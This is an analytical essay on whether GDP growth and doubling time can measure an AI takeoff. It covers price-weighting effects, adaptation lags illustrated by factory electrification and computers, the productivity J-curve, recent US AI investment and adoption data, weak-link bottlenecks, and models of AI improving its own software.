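Wentworth is right about information in the top row, where a 100-fold and a 10,000-fold revolution produce nearly the same GDP because the good's share of spending shrinks toward zero. Output still doubles along the way, so the curve differs from one without any revolution. In the middle row, the good's share stays at half, and GDP reflects every further advance. In the bottom row, the fast-growing good comes to dominate the total.

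His own example falls between the top two rows. The price of brass drops tenfold, people use five times as much of it, and its share of spending falls from a half to a third. Output triples at the old prices and grows by 36 percent at the new ones. The Fisher index, which he did not calculate for this example, rises by a factor of 2.02.

Whether a technology gains or loses weight in GDP therefore depends on whether spending on it rises or falls as it becomes cheaper. Whelan reports large increases in spending on computers in the late 1990s, even as their prices fell rapidly, so computers were not losing weight in GDP then. The revenue of the large AI companies suggests that AI is gaining weight now. That could reverse if AI became so cheap that people had all they could use.

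### The basket in Christiano's definition

Another reader applied a similar objection to Christiano's definition of slow takeoff. Suppose AI makes half of a basket of goods much cheaper to produce and the other half only slightly cheaper. Whether the first half becomes 10 or 10,000 times cheaper then makes little difference to measured output, because the second half accounts for nearly all the remaining cost. But AI would surely cause different amounts of upheaval in the two cases, and Christiano's definition is meant to capture that upheaval. The reader therefore thought the definition might be too narrow and too sensitive to the choice of basket.

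If each half of the basket costs $50 and only the first half gets cheaper, a tenfold price cut in that half lowers the total cost from $100 to $55, and a 10,000-fold cut lowers it to just over $50. The original $100 buys about 1.8 baskets after the tenfold cut and about 2.0 after the 10,000-fold cut.

This assumes that people keep buying the two halves in fixed proportions. Official chained GDP has no fixed basket, and if people kept splitting their spending equally between the two halves, output would grow 3.2-fold in the first case and 100-fold in the second. So the objection fails as a general claim about GDP, but it holds wherever people have little use for more of the cheaper goods. It also shows that the definition needs to specify an index, because in the two-good example the choice of index alone determines whether the takeoff counts as fast or slow.

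### Trammell on new goods

All of these calculations keep the list of goods fixed. In *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* (2026), Trammell, a researcher at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, argues that new goods create a deeper problem. The paper begins with the conditions under which chained growth does track prosperity. Everyone must have the same preferences, and they must be homothetic, meaning that a person whose budget doubles buys twice as much of everything. Growth in real consumption then equals growth in an index of how well off people are, and the order in which goods improve makes no difference, provided that buyers respond to prices at once.

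Neither condition holds. For example, Elon Musk spends a smaller share of his budget on basic calories than a starving person does. Trammell and Jones (2026) write in *When GDP Misleads* that economists have understood the resulting problem since the 1970s but commonly ignore it.

Trammell's example begins with an economy that produces only food, and food output grows by 5 percent a year. Someone then invents string quartets, whose supply grows by 1 percent a year once it is more than negligible. People tire of additional food, so they spend a rising share of their money on music, and real GDP growth falls from 5 percent toward 1 percent. The doubling time lengthens from 14 years to 70, though everyone has as much food as they would have had without the quartets, and music as well. If the quartets later disappeared, real GDP would end up lower than if no one had invented them, even though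 the amount of food would be the same.

GDP still looks like a good measure in most comparisons people make. Richer countries can afford more of the goods that exist at a given time, good years have higher output than bad ones, and over centuries both technology and output have risen. Trammell accepts all three correlations but denies that they show which of two possible futures is better, because the one with more inventions may have slower measured growth. Growth may be slower partly because researchers who must improve many goods can devote less effort to each.

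In a more extreme model, every good eventually becomes free and unlimited, each at its own date. By then its share of spending has fallen to zero, and people have shifted their spending to goods that are still scarce. Production of every good explodes, yet real GDP grows at a constant rate, which is 400 percent per unit of time in the units Trammell chose. Horii (2024), in *Non-Exponential Growth Theory*, shows that steady measured growth is also possible when new goods arrive at a constant rate and neither quantity, quality nor variety grows exponentially.

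Trammell tentatively suggests that something like this explains why growth in the richest economies has been nearly constant since birth rates fell. Before that, most world growth came from producing more people, in effect more copies of the same thing. Since then, more of it has come from new kinds of goods. If he is right, the short doublings that Hanson and Christiano hoped to extrapolate from history measure different things before and after birth rates fell.

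### Why full automation has an ambiguous effect

If robots can produce everything, including more robots, the usual prediction is explosive growth. If each robot can build A robots in a year and society devotes a share s of output to building them, the number of robots grows at the rate s × A. Under homothetic preferences, real GDP grows at the same rate. Better technology raises A. Trammell bases a lower bound on how high A could go on octopuses, some of which can multiply 250,000-fold in a year.

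But the same advance may also make new goods possible. In an earlier and simpler example, he assumed that output of the original good grows by 2 percent a year until full automation, which also introduces a second good. For the next 14 years, productivity in both goods rises by 30 percent a year, and all the additional capacity goes into the second. Productivity then doubles every year in the first good and stops improving in the second. By then the first good accounts for only one sixty-seventh of spending, so GDP grows by 1.5 percent a year, slower than before automation. Without the second good, GDP would be doubling every year.

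This differs from the familiar argument that jobs only people can do will hold growth back, since here machines produce everything. A reader objected that the slowdown comes from the shape of people's preferences and would occur without automation. Trammell agreed that the mechanism was closely related to older accounts of slow-growing sectors, but replied that automation may change which goods exist, so it need not be a coincidence if the two happen together. He would still be surprised if new goods alone outweighed the effect of faster production.

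In this example, the doubling time also gives plenty of warning. GDP grows by 30 percent a year during those 14 years, so it doubles in well under four years. Someone watching the doubling time would see the transformation begin but later wrongly conclude that it had ended.

In his 2026 essay, Trammell treats growth six or seven orders of magnitude faster than today's as a natural central case if everything is automated, but his middle 50 percent range for that case runs from one to 12 orders of magnitude. He also gives about a one in three chance that something in fixed supply holds GDP back before growth has risen more than tenfold. Overall, his median estimate for peak growth is about ten times today's rate. With world growth at 3 percent today, GDP would then double in a little over two and a half years.

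### Welfare and capability

GDP can be a poor measure of both how well off people are and what their technology can do. Critics often conflate these problems, but a remedy for one may not help with the other. Trammell lists several changes that would make GDP a better guide to welfare, such as counting home cooking, valuing better weather, and surveying people about how much they would need to be paid to give up free software. None of them would measure how much more powerful computers had become. He thinks they would not solve the problem of new goods either.

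The reader who defended GDP's weights was mainly answering the complaint about welfare. Cheap wine in 2058 deserves little weight in a measure of how much better life has become. Wentworth's strongest point is about capability. When buyers already have enough of a good, a measure based on the value of one more unit is nearly the same after a 100-fold advance as after a 10,000-fold one.

Valuing output at old prices does not solve the capability problem. Wentworth later wrote that GDP at 1960 prices is no better as a measure of value, but he still considered it the right kind of GDP for judging how strange the present would look to someone from 1960. Trammell rejects fixed base-year prices by imagining the oceans turned into orange juice. Output would grow enormously at the old price of juice, though the economy would hardly have changed. He tentatively grants that chained growth may be a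 reasonable proxy for how fast the world seems to be changing, if people's spending roughly follows their attention.

He has also cautioned against using growth forecasts as a proxy for AI's geopolitical effects, though he once thought the two were much more closely linked. A system that could break a rival's encryption might cost little to run and have only one customer, a government. It would add almost nothing to GDP at any year's prices, and even a perfect index of consumer welfare would give it little weight.

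## Why the rest of the economy follows late

Price weights can hide a technology's effect on measured output even when people already use it. The effect can also come late, because an invention adds nothing to output until someone puts it to work. This adaptation lag has at least four parts: adoption, reorganization of work, construction of physical capital, and permission by law or custom. Some of these could shorten as technology speeds up, while others depend on how fast people learn, build and decide.

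### Four kinds of lag

Adoption means starting to use a technology at all. Customers can get software over the internet as soon as a company releases it, so the remaining adoption lag comes mostly from habit, attention and budgets. It could shrink further if AI products become easier to use.

Reorganizing a firm's work around the new tool takes longer. In a Federal Reserve note, *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) distinguish the cost of running an AI model from the fixed cost of fitting it into a firm's own systems, which no one can observe directly. A model may do an isolated task well long before a firm can rely on it for a complete workflow. AI could do some of this fitting, such as writing the software that connects a model to company records, but staff still have to learn new jobs, and managers have to agree on who is responsible for what. A new firm can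 skip much of this by designing its procedures around AI from the start, but it then has to win customers from older firms.

A technology needs physical capital, including factories, power lines, machines and data centers. Better design tools do little for a building site that is short of workers. The National Memo's *Third-Quarter Growth Driven By AI Bubble Still Leaves Economy Vulnerable* cites widespread reports of US businesses unable to find construction workers in 2026. It also notes that prices for computers and related equipment, after falling for decades, rose at an annual rate of 13.1 percent in the third quarter. Robots might eventually build much faster than people, but someone has to manufacture them first.

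Governments can hold back a technology that is otherwise ready by withholding permission to use it. The post *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of "slow takeoff"* describes the view that governments will stop AI from transforming fields such as housing and medicine unless the AI is powerful enough to upend politics. Very capable AI could then exist without making everyone rich. Technology alone does not shorten this lag, but a single decision can end it overnight, so it is hard to forecast from past trends.

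If the lags occur one after another, cutting the shortest one barely reduces the total. Suppose adoption takes one year, permission two, construction three and reorganization five. Cutting adoption to a month shortens the total from 11 years to about 10. Amdahl's law applies here to a whole economy, as it did earlier to a team.

### Factory electrification

The standard historical example is the electrification of American factories. The economic historian Paul David (1990) offered it as a precedent in *The Dynamo and the Computer*, after economists in the 1980s were puzzled that rapid innovation, above all in microelectronics, had brought disappointing productivity gains.

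A steam-powered factory ran on one large engine. As the history site HNN explains, its machines stood on several floors stacked around the engine, and drive belts running at the same speed carried power to them. Replacing the steam engine with an electric motor and leaving everything else in place made the factory only slightly more efficient. The large gains came from giving each machine its own motor, an arrangement called unit drive. Machines could then stand wherever the flow of work required, but taking advantage of this often meant a new floor plan or a new building.

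Thomas Edison introduced central generating stations in 1881. The table shows how slowly electric motors then spread. Its figures come from David (2000), *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, except those for 1929, which come from Devine (1983).

| Date | Electric motors' share of the power driving machinery in US manufacturing |
|---|---|
| End of the 1880s | under 0.5% |
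| 1899 | about 5% |
| 1904 | about 11% |
| 1929 | about 78% |

The effect on productivity came even later. Total factor productivity (TFP) is the output that a given quantity of labor and capital yields. According to *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, TFP in manufacturing grew by less than 1 percent a year for more than a quarter of a century, then by an average of 6 percent a year from 1919 to 1929. At those rates, it rose by at most 28 percent in the first 25 years and by 79 percent in the ten years after 1919.

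David found that the surge was strongly associated with the spread of unit drive. This does not rule out other causes, but growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main branches of manufacturing, so the cause was probably something they had in common. In 1910, almost 30 years after Edison's first power stations, someone judging electricity by productivity figures would have concluded that it did not matter much.

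### Computers and the productivity paradox

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote that one could see the computer age "everywhere but in the productivity statistics". US TFP grew by about 1.4 percent a year from 1890 to 1966, but by only 0.04 percent a year from 1966 to 1989. Labor productivity (output per hour worked) grew by only 0.83 percent a year between 1988 and 1996, over two percentage points less than in the 1950s and 1960s.

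David sorts the explanations for the slowdown into three groups: that the statistics missed the gains, that enthusiasts had oversold computers, and that the gains were real but needed a long and costly transition. He favors the third, though he thinks mismeasurement made the slowdown look worse.

David discusses an argument by the economist Daniel Sichel that uses the same weighting as the fast-sector arithmetic. From 1987 to 1993 the stock of computer hardware grew by about 17 percent a year and that of software by 15 percent, but their earnings were only about 0.9 and 0.7 percent of output. Together they therefore added only 0.26 percentage points a year to output growth. David replied that this did not explain why TFP growth had collapsed.

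He compared how far the two technologies had spread. Computers provided 0.56 percent of the services of all business equipment in 1979 and 13.8 percent in 1990. By that measure, computers had spread about as far through the economy in the late 1980s as electricity had through factories around 1900, so Solow was looking for the gains roughly two decades too early.

David also thought personal computers had spread in a way that delayed the gains. They displaced single-purpose machines, such as dedicated word processors, because people could use them for almost anything. Offices produced more and better-looking documents, but work hardly changed, and many personal computers served as terminals for the mainframe they were supposed to replace. Productivity growth picked up in the late 1990s. An article in Mint (2026) attributes much of that revival to retailers, which used computers to transform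 logistics and inventory management.

Faster technological progress did not shorten the lag in these cases. Computers improved far faster than electric motors had, but they spread at almost exactly the same rate as the motors that drove individual tools and machines. Computers did go from about 0.5 to 38 percent of equipment services in 18 years, while electric motors took 25 years to cover the same range. But those computer figures count improvements in quality and the motor figures do not, and David thought the first comparison was fairer.

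Two cases are limited evidence, and economists study these two because both technologies eventually succeeded. David warned that no market mechanism guarantees a revival, and that firms can spend years on methods they later abandon. Still, the two cases show that a technology can be of major importance despite a lag of several decades.

### The productivity J-curve

*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) models how such a transition distorts the statistics. A new technology needs intangible investment, such as training, redesigned procedures and new business models. This investment uses labor and money that could have produced goods for sale, but national accounts measure most of the resulting assets poorly or not at all.

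In a simple example, an economy has 100 workers, each producing one unit of goods a year. For three years, ten of them stop producing goods and redesign the work instead, which creates ten units of intangible capital a year. Each unit of this capital raises yearly output by a quarter of a unit, starting the year after it is created. In the fourth year, the ten workers return to producing goods.

| Year | Goods produced (measured output) | Intangible investment (unmeasured) | True output | Measured growth | True growth |
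|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | | |
| 1 | 90 | 10 | 100 | −10% | 0% |
| 2 | 92.5 | 10 | 102.5 | 2.8% | 2.5% |
| 3 | 95 | 10 | 105 | 2.7% | 2.4% |
| 4 | 107.5 | 0 | 107.5 | 13.2% | 2.4% |

In year 1 people work as much and produce as much value as before, but statisticians count only the goods, so measured productivity falls by a tenth. In year 4 it jumps, mostly because workers return to production. The rest of the jump is the return on capital that never appeared in the accounts, so statisticians record it as a gain in TFP. On a graph, measured productivity dips below its true path and later rises above it, roughly in the shape of a J.

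Measured growth is wrong only when the unmeasured share of output changes. If that share is i, measured output is (1 − i) times true output, so measured growth is too low while i rises and too high while i falls. If an economy always devotes a tenth of its output to unmeasured intangibles, its measured output is 10% too low, but its measured doubling time is accurate.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied their method to the United States and estimate that TFP at the end of 2017 was 15.9 percent higher than official measures, after adjusting for intangibles related to computer hardware and software. If that is right, official figures still understated TFP 30 years after Solow's remark. The exact size of the gap is somewhat uncertain because the estimate depends on inferring the value of assets that firms rarely sell.

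The J-curve also affects Christiano's four-year test, because it moves measured growth from early years to later ones and so makes a takeoff look more sudden than it is. But for measured growth to stay at 2.6 percent during a four-year doubling, firms would have to move about 14 percent of all output into unmeasured investment in the first year, and more than a quarter by the second. A shift that large would be hard to miss, because the supply of ordinary goods would fall far short of what the economy could produce.

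A theory that predicts weak productivity before a boom can also be used to excuse a technology that never delivers. The J-curve is a real explanation only if firms are making the intangible investments and productivity later surges.

### Growth from building AI

AI can raise GDP through investment and through use. Building a data center adds to GDP as investment, even if no one ever uses it. Using AI raises GDP only if it helps people produce more or better goods and services. Only growth from use can show how long the rest of the economy takes to adapt to AI.

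US output grew by 2.2 percent in 2025. According to The Business Times' *Wall Street sees US growth slowing in 2027 as AI boom fades* (2026), forecasters expected growth of 2.6 percent for 2026 and between 1.9 and 2.5 percent for 2027. At 2.6 percent a year, output would take 27 years to double, so whatever effect AI is having, the economy as a whole is growing far too slowly to double in four years.

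Estimates of how much of this growth comes from building AI differ greatly. The Harvard economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92 percent of US growth in the first half of 2025, though it was only 4 percent of GDP (Fortune, 2025). He added that growth would probably not have been close to zero without this investment, because interest rates and electricity prices would have been lower and other sectors would have grown more.

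The 92 percent also includes equipment made abroad. Statisticians subtract imports when they calculate GDP, so a server built overseas adds nothing to GDP on balance. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) describes the resulting gap between the size of the investment boom and its effect on GDP. According to ColoradoBiz (2026), the analyst Joseph Politano subtracted the imports and found that AI spending contributed about 0.2 percentage points of the 2.2 percent growth in 2025, or about a tenth.

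In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) later estimated the effect with the Federal Reserve's large model of the US economy. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on computers, communication equipment and data centers exceeded its 2015–2022 trend by 1.3 percent of GDP. Furman assumed that 75 percent of this extra spending went to imports and used the model to calculate how interest rates and the rest of the economy would respond. In the model, GDP was about 0.3 percent higher than without the buildout. Including the stock market boom, which makes shareholders richer and more willing to spend, raised the effect to 0.6 percent.

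The level of output rose by 0.3 percent over a little more than two years, which added only about 0.13 percentage points a year to growth. That would shorten the doubling time from about 28 years to 27. Furman stresses that this is only one model, and he left out any gain in productivity.

Construction spending also has to keep rising to keep adding to growth. Furman finds that if the buildout stays at 1.6 percent of GDP, the share it was about to reach, its effect levels off, with GDP about 0.45 percent higher at the end of 2028. This is one reason forecasters expected slower growth in 2027 even though they did not expect AI investment to fall.

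Imports do not cancel out in gross world product, because a chip that the United States imports is part of another country's output. On Furman's figures, the spending above trend is roughly $440 billion a year, or 0.4 percent of a world economy of $100 trillion. If it displaced nothing else, it would have added about 0.2 percentage points a year to world growth over the same period.

Spending on data centers and power has probably displaced other construction. Furman reports that nonresidential construction outside these two categories fell by 13 percent in a year, after adjusting for costs. When suppliers cannot keep up, additional spending also raises prices more than output. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper by Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), finds that price increases for memory chips, software and other goods linked to AI were large enough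 to raise overall inflation. These are signs of the physical lag, which now slows the construction of AI as well as its use.

### How widely and how deeply firms use AI

The US Census Bureau asks firms every two weeks whether they use AI. At the beginning of 2025, about 9 percent of firms planned to use it within six months, and by the end of June about that share did, according to a Federal Reserve note (2026). From December 2025 to May 2026, the share was between 17 and 20 percent, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Among firms with at least 250 employees, it was 37 percent.

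Part of the increase came from a change in the question. Until November 2025 the bureau asked about AI use "in producing goods or services", and since then it has asked about use in any business function. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That’s not happening* weighted answers to the old question by employment and found 11 percent in late 2025, slightly less than before. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) used the new question and reports an employment-weighted 32 percent for November 2025 to January 2026. Adoption cannot have tripled in a few weeks, so comparing figures from before and after the change is a poor measure of how fast it grew.

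The apparent spread of AI also depends on how much use counts as adoption. The next table combines that study's figures with estimates in Mint of how much Americans use generative AI, which produces text, images or code.

| Measure of use in the United States | Share |
|---|---|
| Workers who used generative AI at work, November 2025 | 41% |
| Employment-weighted share of firms using AI in any function, November 2025 to January 2026 | 32% |
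| Firms using AI in any function, same period | 18% |
| Working-age adults who use generative AI every day | about 13% |
| Work hours involving generative AI, mid-2025 | 5.7% |

Reorganization has gone less far than adoption. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* finds that 57 percent of the firms using AI use it in three or fewer business functions. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports on a Goldman Sachs survey from August 2026, in which 86 percent of small businesses had adopted AI but only 15 percent had fully integrated it into their core operations. The respondents were alumni of a Goldman Sachs business program, so the 86 percent figure is probably too high for small businesses in general. The gap between the two figures is more informative because both come from the same respondents.

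Larger surveys have found similar results. @IT's *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (2026) summarizes a study of about 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Of these firms, 69 percent used AI, but 89 percent reported no effect on productivity over the previous three years. The executives used AI for about an hour and a half a week. They expected it to raise productivity by a total of 1.4 percent over the next three years, and 60 percent expected no effect. *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) surveyed US executives who were more positive, but measured gains still lagged behind the gains they perceived. It describes adoption as "widespread but shallow".

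Shallow use is consistent with the history of factory motors and personal computers. It is weaker support for the J-curve, which depends on firms investing heavily in new ways of working. If most firms have barely begun to do so, the dip is still to come and the surge is further away.

### AI in the productivity figures

An article in Mint estimates how much the use of AI could have added to US productivity. The share of work hours involving generative AI rose from 4.1 percent in late 2024 to 5.7 percent in mid-2025, an increase of 1.6 percentage points. Studies in real workplaces find average productivity gains of 15 to 30 percent on tasks where people use it. Multiplying the increase in hours by these gains gives about 0.25 to 0.5 percentage points of additional productivity growth in a year. According to the article, this estimate is almost certainly too high, because it assumes that workers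 spend all the time they save on equally valuable work.

Even half a percentage point would matter, since raising growth from 1.7 to 2.2 percent cuts the doubling time from 41 years to 32. But an effect of that size is hard to find in official figures, because single quarters are too erratic to show it. In the third quarter of 2026, US labor productivity grew at an annual rate of 3.6 percent, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). It was up only 2.1 percent from a year earlier. The Business Times' *US Q3 productivity growth unrevised* (2026) gives a wider gap for the third quarter of 2025, when productivity grew at an annual rate of 4.9 percent but was up 1.9 percent from a year earlier.

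Over a longer period, productivity growth has improved, from 1.5 percent a year between 2007 and 2019 to 2.2 percent a year since the end of 2019. Carollo and colleagues think most of this improvement has causes other than AI, because it began before generative AI spread. They find that AI has had a small effect on total productivity so far, though they expect the effect to become large and persistent.

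Soto and colleagues divided the economy into industries with high, medium and low exposure to AI, because the effect should appear first in the most exposed ones. Productivity grows faster in those industries, but the trends in all three groups have been fairly stable, so AI does not yet seem to have changed them. The researchers conclude that the United States is in a "buildout phase".

Economists disagree about whether AI's productivity gains are visible in aggregate statistics yet. In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, Imas (2026) at first wrote that the gains found in individual studies did not yet show up there, but he changed his mind in March 2026 after a large upward revision to the data. Furman also thinks a small gain is beginning to appear, though he calls the signs debatable. The revision shows that errors in the first figures can be larger than the effect economists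 are trying to measure.

### Shorter product cycles

In his case against using GDP to measure AI progress, Kokotajlo imagined that several years might pass between the first demonstration of an AI technology and its wide use. More powerful AI could arrive before the earlier systems had spread, and world growth might then jump from 3 percent a year to 300 percent without a period of 30 percent growth in between. He reports that Christiano was not convinced, because he expected AI products to have much shorter development cycles than past products. Companies could then deploy them and speed up the economy in the months or years before much better versions existed. Kokotajlo found Christiano's examples helpful, but they did not change his view significantly.

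The effect of a lag depends on its length and on how fast the technology improves. Suppose AI's potential output multiplies by r each year, and its actual output reflects the technology of L years earlier. Potential output is then r^L times actual output. If potential output triples every year, it is 1.7 times actual output with a lag of six months, and 243 times actual output with a lag of five years.

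A constant lag, however long, delays the takeoff without making it more sudden. In the additive model with flat human output, a lag of L years moves the whole curve L years later and leaves its shape unchanged, so the four-year test gives the same result. The doubling time is then an accurate indicator of what technology could do L years earlier.

When the lag shrinks, actual AI output grows faster than potential AI output. Suppose potential output grows 2.5-fold a year, which is slow by the test's boundary of about 3. If AI takes over more of the integration work and the lag shrinks by six months every year, each calendar year brings a year and a half of progress into use. Actual output then grows by a factor of 2.5^1.5, or about four, a year, which is fast by the same test. Kokotajlo's jump in growth therefore requires a lag that is long at first and then shrinks quickly. Christiano's gradual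 rise is more likely if the lag is short from the beginning.

There is some evidence for a short lag. The revenue of AI companies has grown many times over in two years, so customers are buying new versions soon after release. Workers used generative AI in 5.7 percent of US work hours less than three years after ChatGPT launched, whereas electric motors took about 18 years from Edison's first power stations to reach 5 percent of factory power. This comparison overstates how quickly AI spread, because an hour that involves AI may include only a few minutes of use.

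A short development cycle speeds up only the developer's part of the process. Customers still have to reorganize, build and get permission, and frequent new versions may get in their way. David argued that constant innovation in personal computers kept offices from settling into efficient routines. A firm that expects a much better model next year also has a reason to postpone an expensive redesign.

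Christiano's side would gain support if productivity in the most exposed industries began growing faster than in other industries within a year or so of each major new generation of AI. Soto and colleagues list such a widening gap among the signs of a broader transformation, along with capital spending that comes with productivity gains. Yearly growth rates would be the better measure because quarterly rates fluctuate too much. The effect would also have to reach industries that use AI but don't produce it, since more revenue for AI companies and more data centers would show only that the fast sector was growing.

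A long lag would look more likely if several more generations of much better models arrived while productivity growth stayed near 2 percent and the share of firms that had fully integrated AI rose only slowly. To distinguish a J-curve from AI simply failing to raise productivity, economists would need to know how much firms spend on training and redesign. If productivity stayed flat despite heavy spending, that would be a sign of a later surge. Without that spending, flat productivity would mean that most firms had not yet started to adapt.

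## Whether the fast sector can keep accelerating without the slow ones

The adaptation lag matters for the economic doubling time only if the fast sector can get far ahead before the slow ones hold it back. AI developers depend on slow sectors for chips, electricity and data centers. They also need skilled people and experiments that use a lot of computing power. If better software can replace most of these inputs, AI can keep accelerating while the rest of the economy changes little. Otherwise the slow sectors will eventually determine how fast AI can advance.

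*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) collects estimates of how much AI development depends on the slower sectors. OpenAI used about 90 percent of its research and development computing in 2024 for experiments and 10 percent for final training runs. Researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training a model. The world's AI computing capacity has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, so recent progress is weak evidence of what software could achieve without new hardware. Local opposition can slow that growth, and it stopped at least 20 US data center projects in the first three months of 2026.

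### How a scarce input limits the total

Economists measure how easily one input replaces another by the elasticity of substitution, σ. If an input becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to another, buyers use about σ percent more of it relative to the other. The standard formula assumes that σ never changes. With a fast input X and a slow input Z, output is

Y = [s × X^((σ − 1)/σ) + (1 − s) × Z^((σ − 1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ − 1))

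Both inputs start at 1, and s is the fast input's initial share of spending. When σ is exactly 1, output is X^s × Z^(1 − s) instead. Hanson's formula for combining growth modes has the same form, with his power a equal to (σ − 1)/σ. The earlier example used a = 1/2, which means σ = 2, so enough AI could still raise output without limit.

If σ is below 1, there is a limit. The table shows what happens when the slow input stays fixed and the fast input starts with 20 percent of spending.

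| Supply of the fast input | Output if σ = 0.5 | Output if σ = 1 | Output if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 1.22 | 1.58 | 2.05 |
| 1,000-fold | 1.25 | 3.98 | 50.8 |
| Unlimited | 1.25 | no limit | no limit |

With σ at 0.5, output can rise by a factor of at most 1/(1 − s), where s is the input's initial share of spending. An input that starts with 2 percent of spending can raise output by only about 2 percent, even if it becomes free and unlimited. This limit is also why a 100-fold and a 10,000-fold revolution produced nearly the same GDP in the earlier example of goods whose prices collapse.

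### Jones's weak links

The economist Charles Jones calls the scarce inputs "weak links", because a chain is only as strong as its weakest link. He points out that a desktop computer gives its user 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s, but doesn't make the user 100 million times as productive (*AI and Our Economic Future*, 2026). Computers can invert a matrix almost instantly, but someone still has to decide which matrix to invert. Jones considers it distinctly possible that AI will push US growth above the steady rate of about 2 percent a year that it has kept for 150 years. But he expects the large gains to come late, because growth speeds up only after machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links.

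A model of automation shows why. Suppose machines can do some tasks in unlimited quantity, and people do the remaining share h. Workers move from the automated tasks to the remaining ones, which each get 1/h times as much labor as before. With σ at 0.5, the abundance of the automated tasks raises output by another factor of 1/h, so total output is 1/h² times what people would produce alone.

If machines take over another 2 percent of all tasks every year, output grows by 4 percent in the first year. It grows by 8.5 percent a year when people still do half the tasks, by 23 percent when they do a fifth, and by 56 percent when they do a tenth. Growth speeds up even though the pace of automation stays the same, because each step removes a larger fraction of the work that still limits output. Real machines have limited output, so actual growth would start more slowly.

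This would be a slow takeoff by Christiano's four-year test, because output grows 4.7-fold in the four years before the first one-year doubling begins. People still do about 7 percent of the tasks at that point. Weak links can therefore make the economic doubling time give more warning of full automation, though it would still be a poor measure of how good machines already were at the tasks they did.

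Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, used a similar model to study past US growth. They find that machines' productivity at individual tasks has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people's. The gains from automation come mainly from moving work from people to machines that improve faster. Their figures are preliminary. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk by the two economists, attributes about half of past growth to automation. A great deal of automation can therefore happen without growth accelerating.

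Even people who expect rapid progress in AI disagree about how fast the economy will grow. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) endorses Jones's argument. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) reports that growth reaches 13 percent by 2040 in Jones's fastest scenario, a doubling time of 5.7 years. Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30 percent by then, a doubling time of at most about 2.6 years, because automation may come earlier than Jones assumes. Part of the disagreement is therefore about when machines will be able to do the remaining tasks, and the weak-link argument alone does not determine that.

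### AI that improves AI software

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could design even better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion". *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes the same process as a loop in which better AI systems add to the research workforce, which then produces still better systems. If software alone can drive the loop, it does not have to wait for new chip factories or for other industries to adopt AI.

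The usual model adapts one that Jones published in 1995. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how little computing it needs for a given result, and let R be research effort. Efficiency then improves at the rate

dA/dt = δ × R^λ × A^(1 − β)

where δ is a constant. The power λ is at most 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The power β is above 0 because ideas become harder to find. With a fixed amount of research effort, efficiency keeps improving, but by a smaller percentage each year.

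Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers. Doubling the software's efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers those computers can run, so R rises in proportion to A and the equation becomes

dA/dt = constant × A^(1 + λ − β)

The ratio r = λ/β is the return to research effort, or how many times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1, because each round of progress then provides more than enough researchers to overcome the greater difficulty of the next.

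For example, if λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, then r is 1.5 and each doubling of efficiency takes 13 percent less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes six months, efficiency would become infinite in less than four years. Roodman's model of world output also reaches infinity in a finite time. If β is 0.75 instead, r is 0.8 and each doubling takes 11 percent longer than the last.

Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* explains how to estimate r from historical data by comparing the growth of software efficiency with the growth of research effort. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* made this comparison, measuring effort by the number of human researchers, and found that efficiency had probably grown faster. Its model implies that the first systems able to fully automate AI research could produce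 far better ones within months, even with fixed computing power.

Such estimates come from a period when research teams grew a few-fold each year. They may not apply if the number of AI researchers suddenly rises a thousandfold, because some research steps have to happen in order. As its article's title indicates, Epoch AI thinks these limits on parallel work could delay an explosion.

### Computing power as a second input

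The condition r > 1 assumes that AI labor is the only thing research needs. If experiments also need computing power, doubling the number of AI researchers less than doubles research effort.

Suppose doubling AI labor multiplies research effort by 2^w when computing for experiments stays fixed. The condition then becomes r × w > 1. For a cost-minimizing firm, w is roughly labor's share of research spending. If w is one third, in line with the estimate for researchers' salaries, r has to exceed 3. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists published estimates of r with central values between about 0.8 and 4, and most of them are below 3.

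A constant w means that σ is 1. If σ is below 1, w shrinks as the AI workforce outgrows the supply of computing power, so the loop may accelerate for a while but eventually weakens. If σ is above 1, w grows and the loop becomes stronger. Researchers do not know which case holds. Tadepalli reports estimates that range from no substitution to easy substitution, and Cunningham and colleagues say one attempt to measure σ was inconclusive.

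Training also requires computing power, and some improvements in algorithms help only very large models. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that algorithms have recently improved about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at a small one. In their extreme example, an AI system's capability is T × A or T², whichever is smaller, where T is the computing power used to train it and A is the quality of its algorithms. If T is fixed, better algorithms stop helping once A reaches T. Many AI researchers could then make discoveries that nobody had enough chips to use.

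### Whether the loop is strong enough

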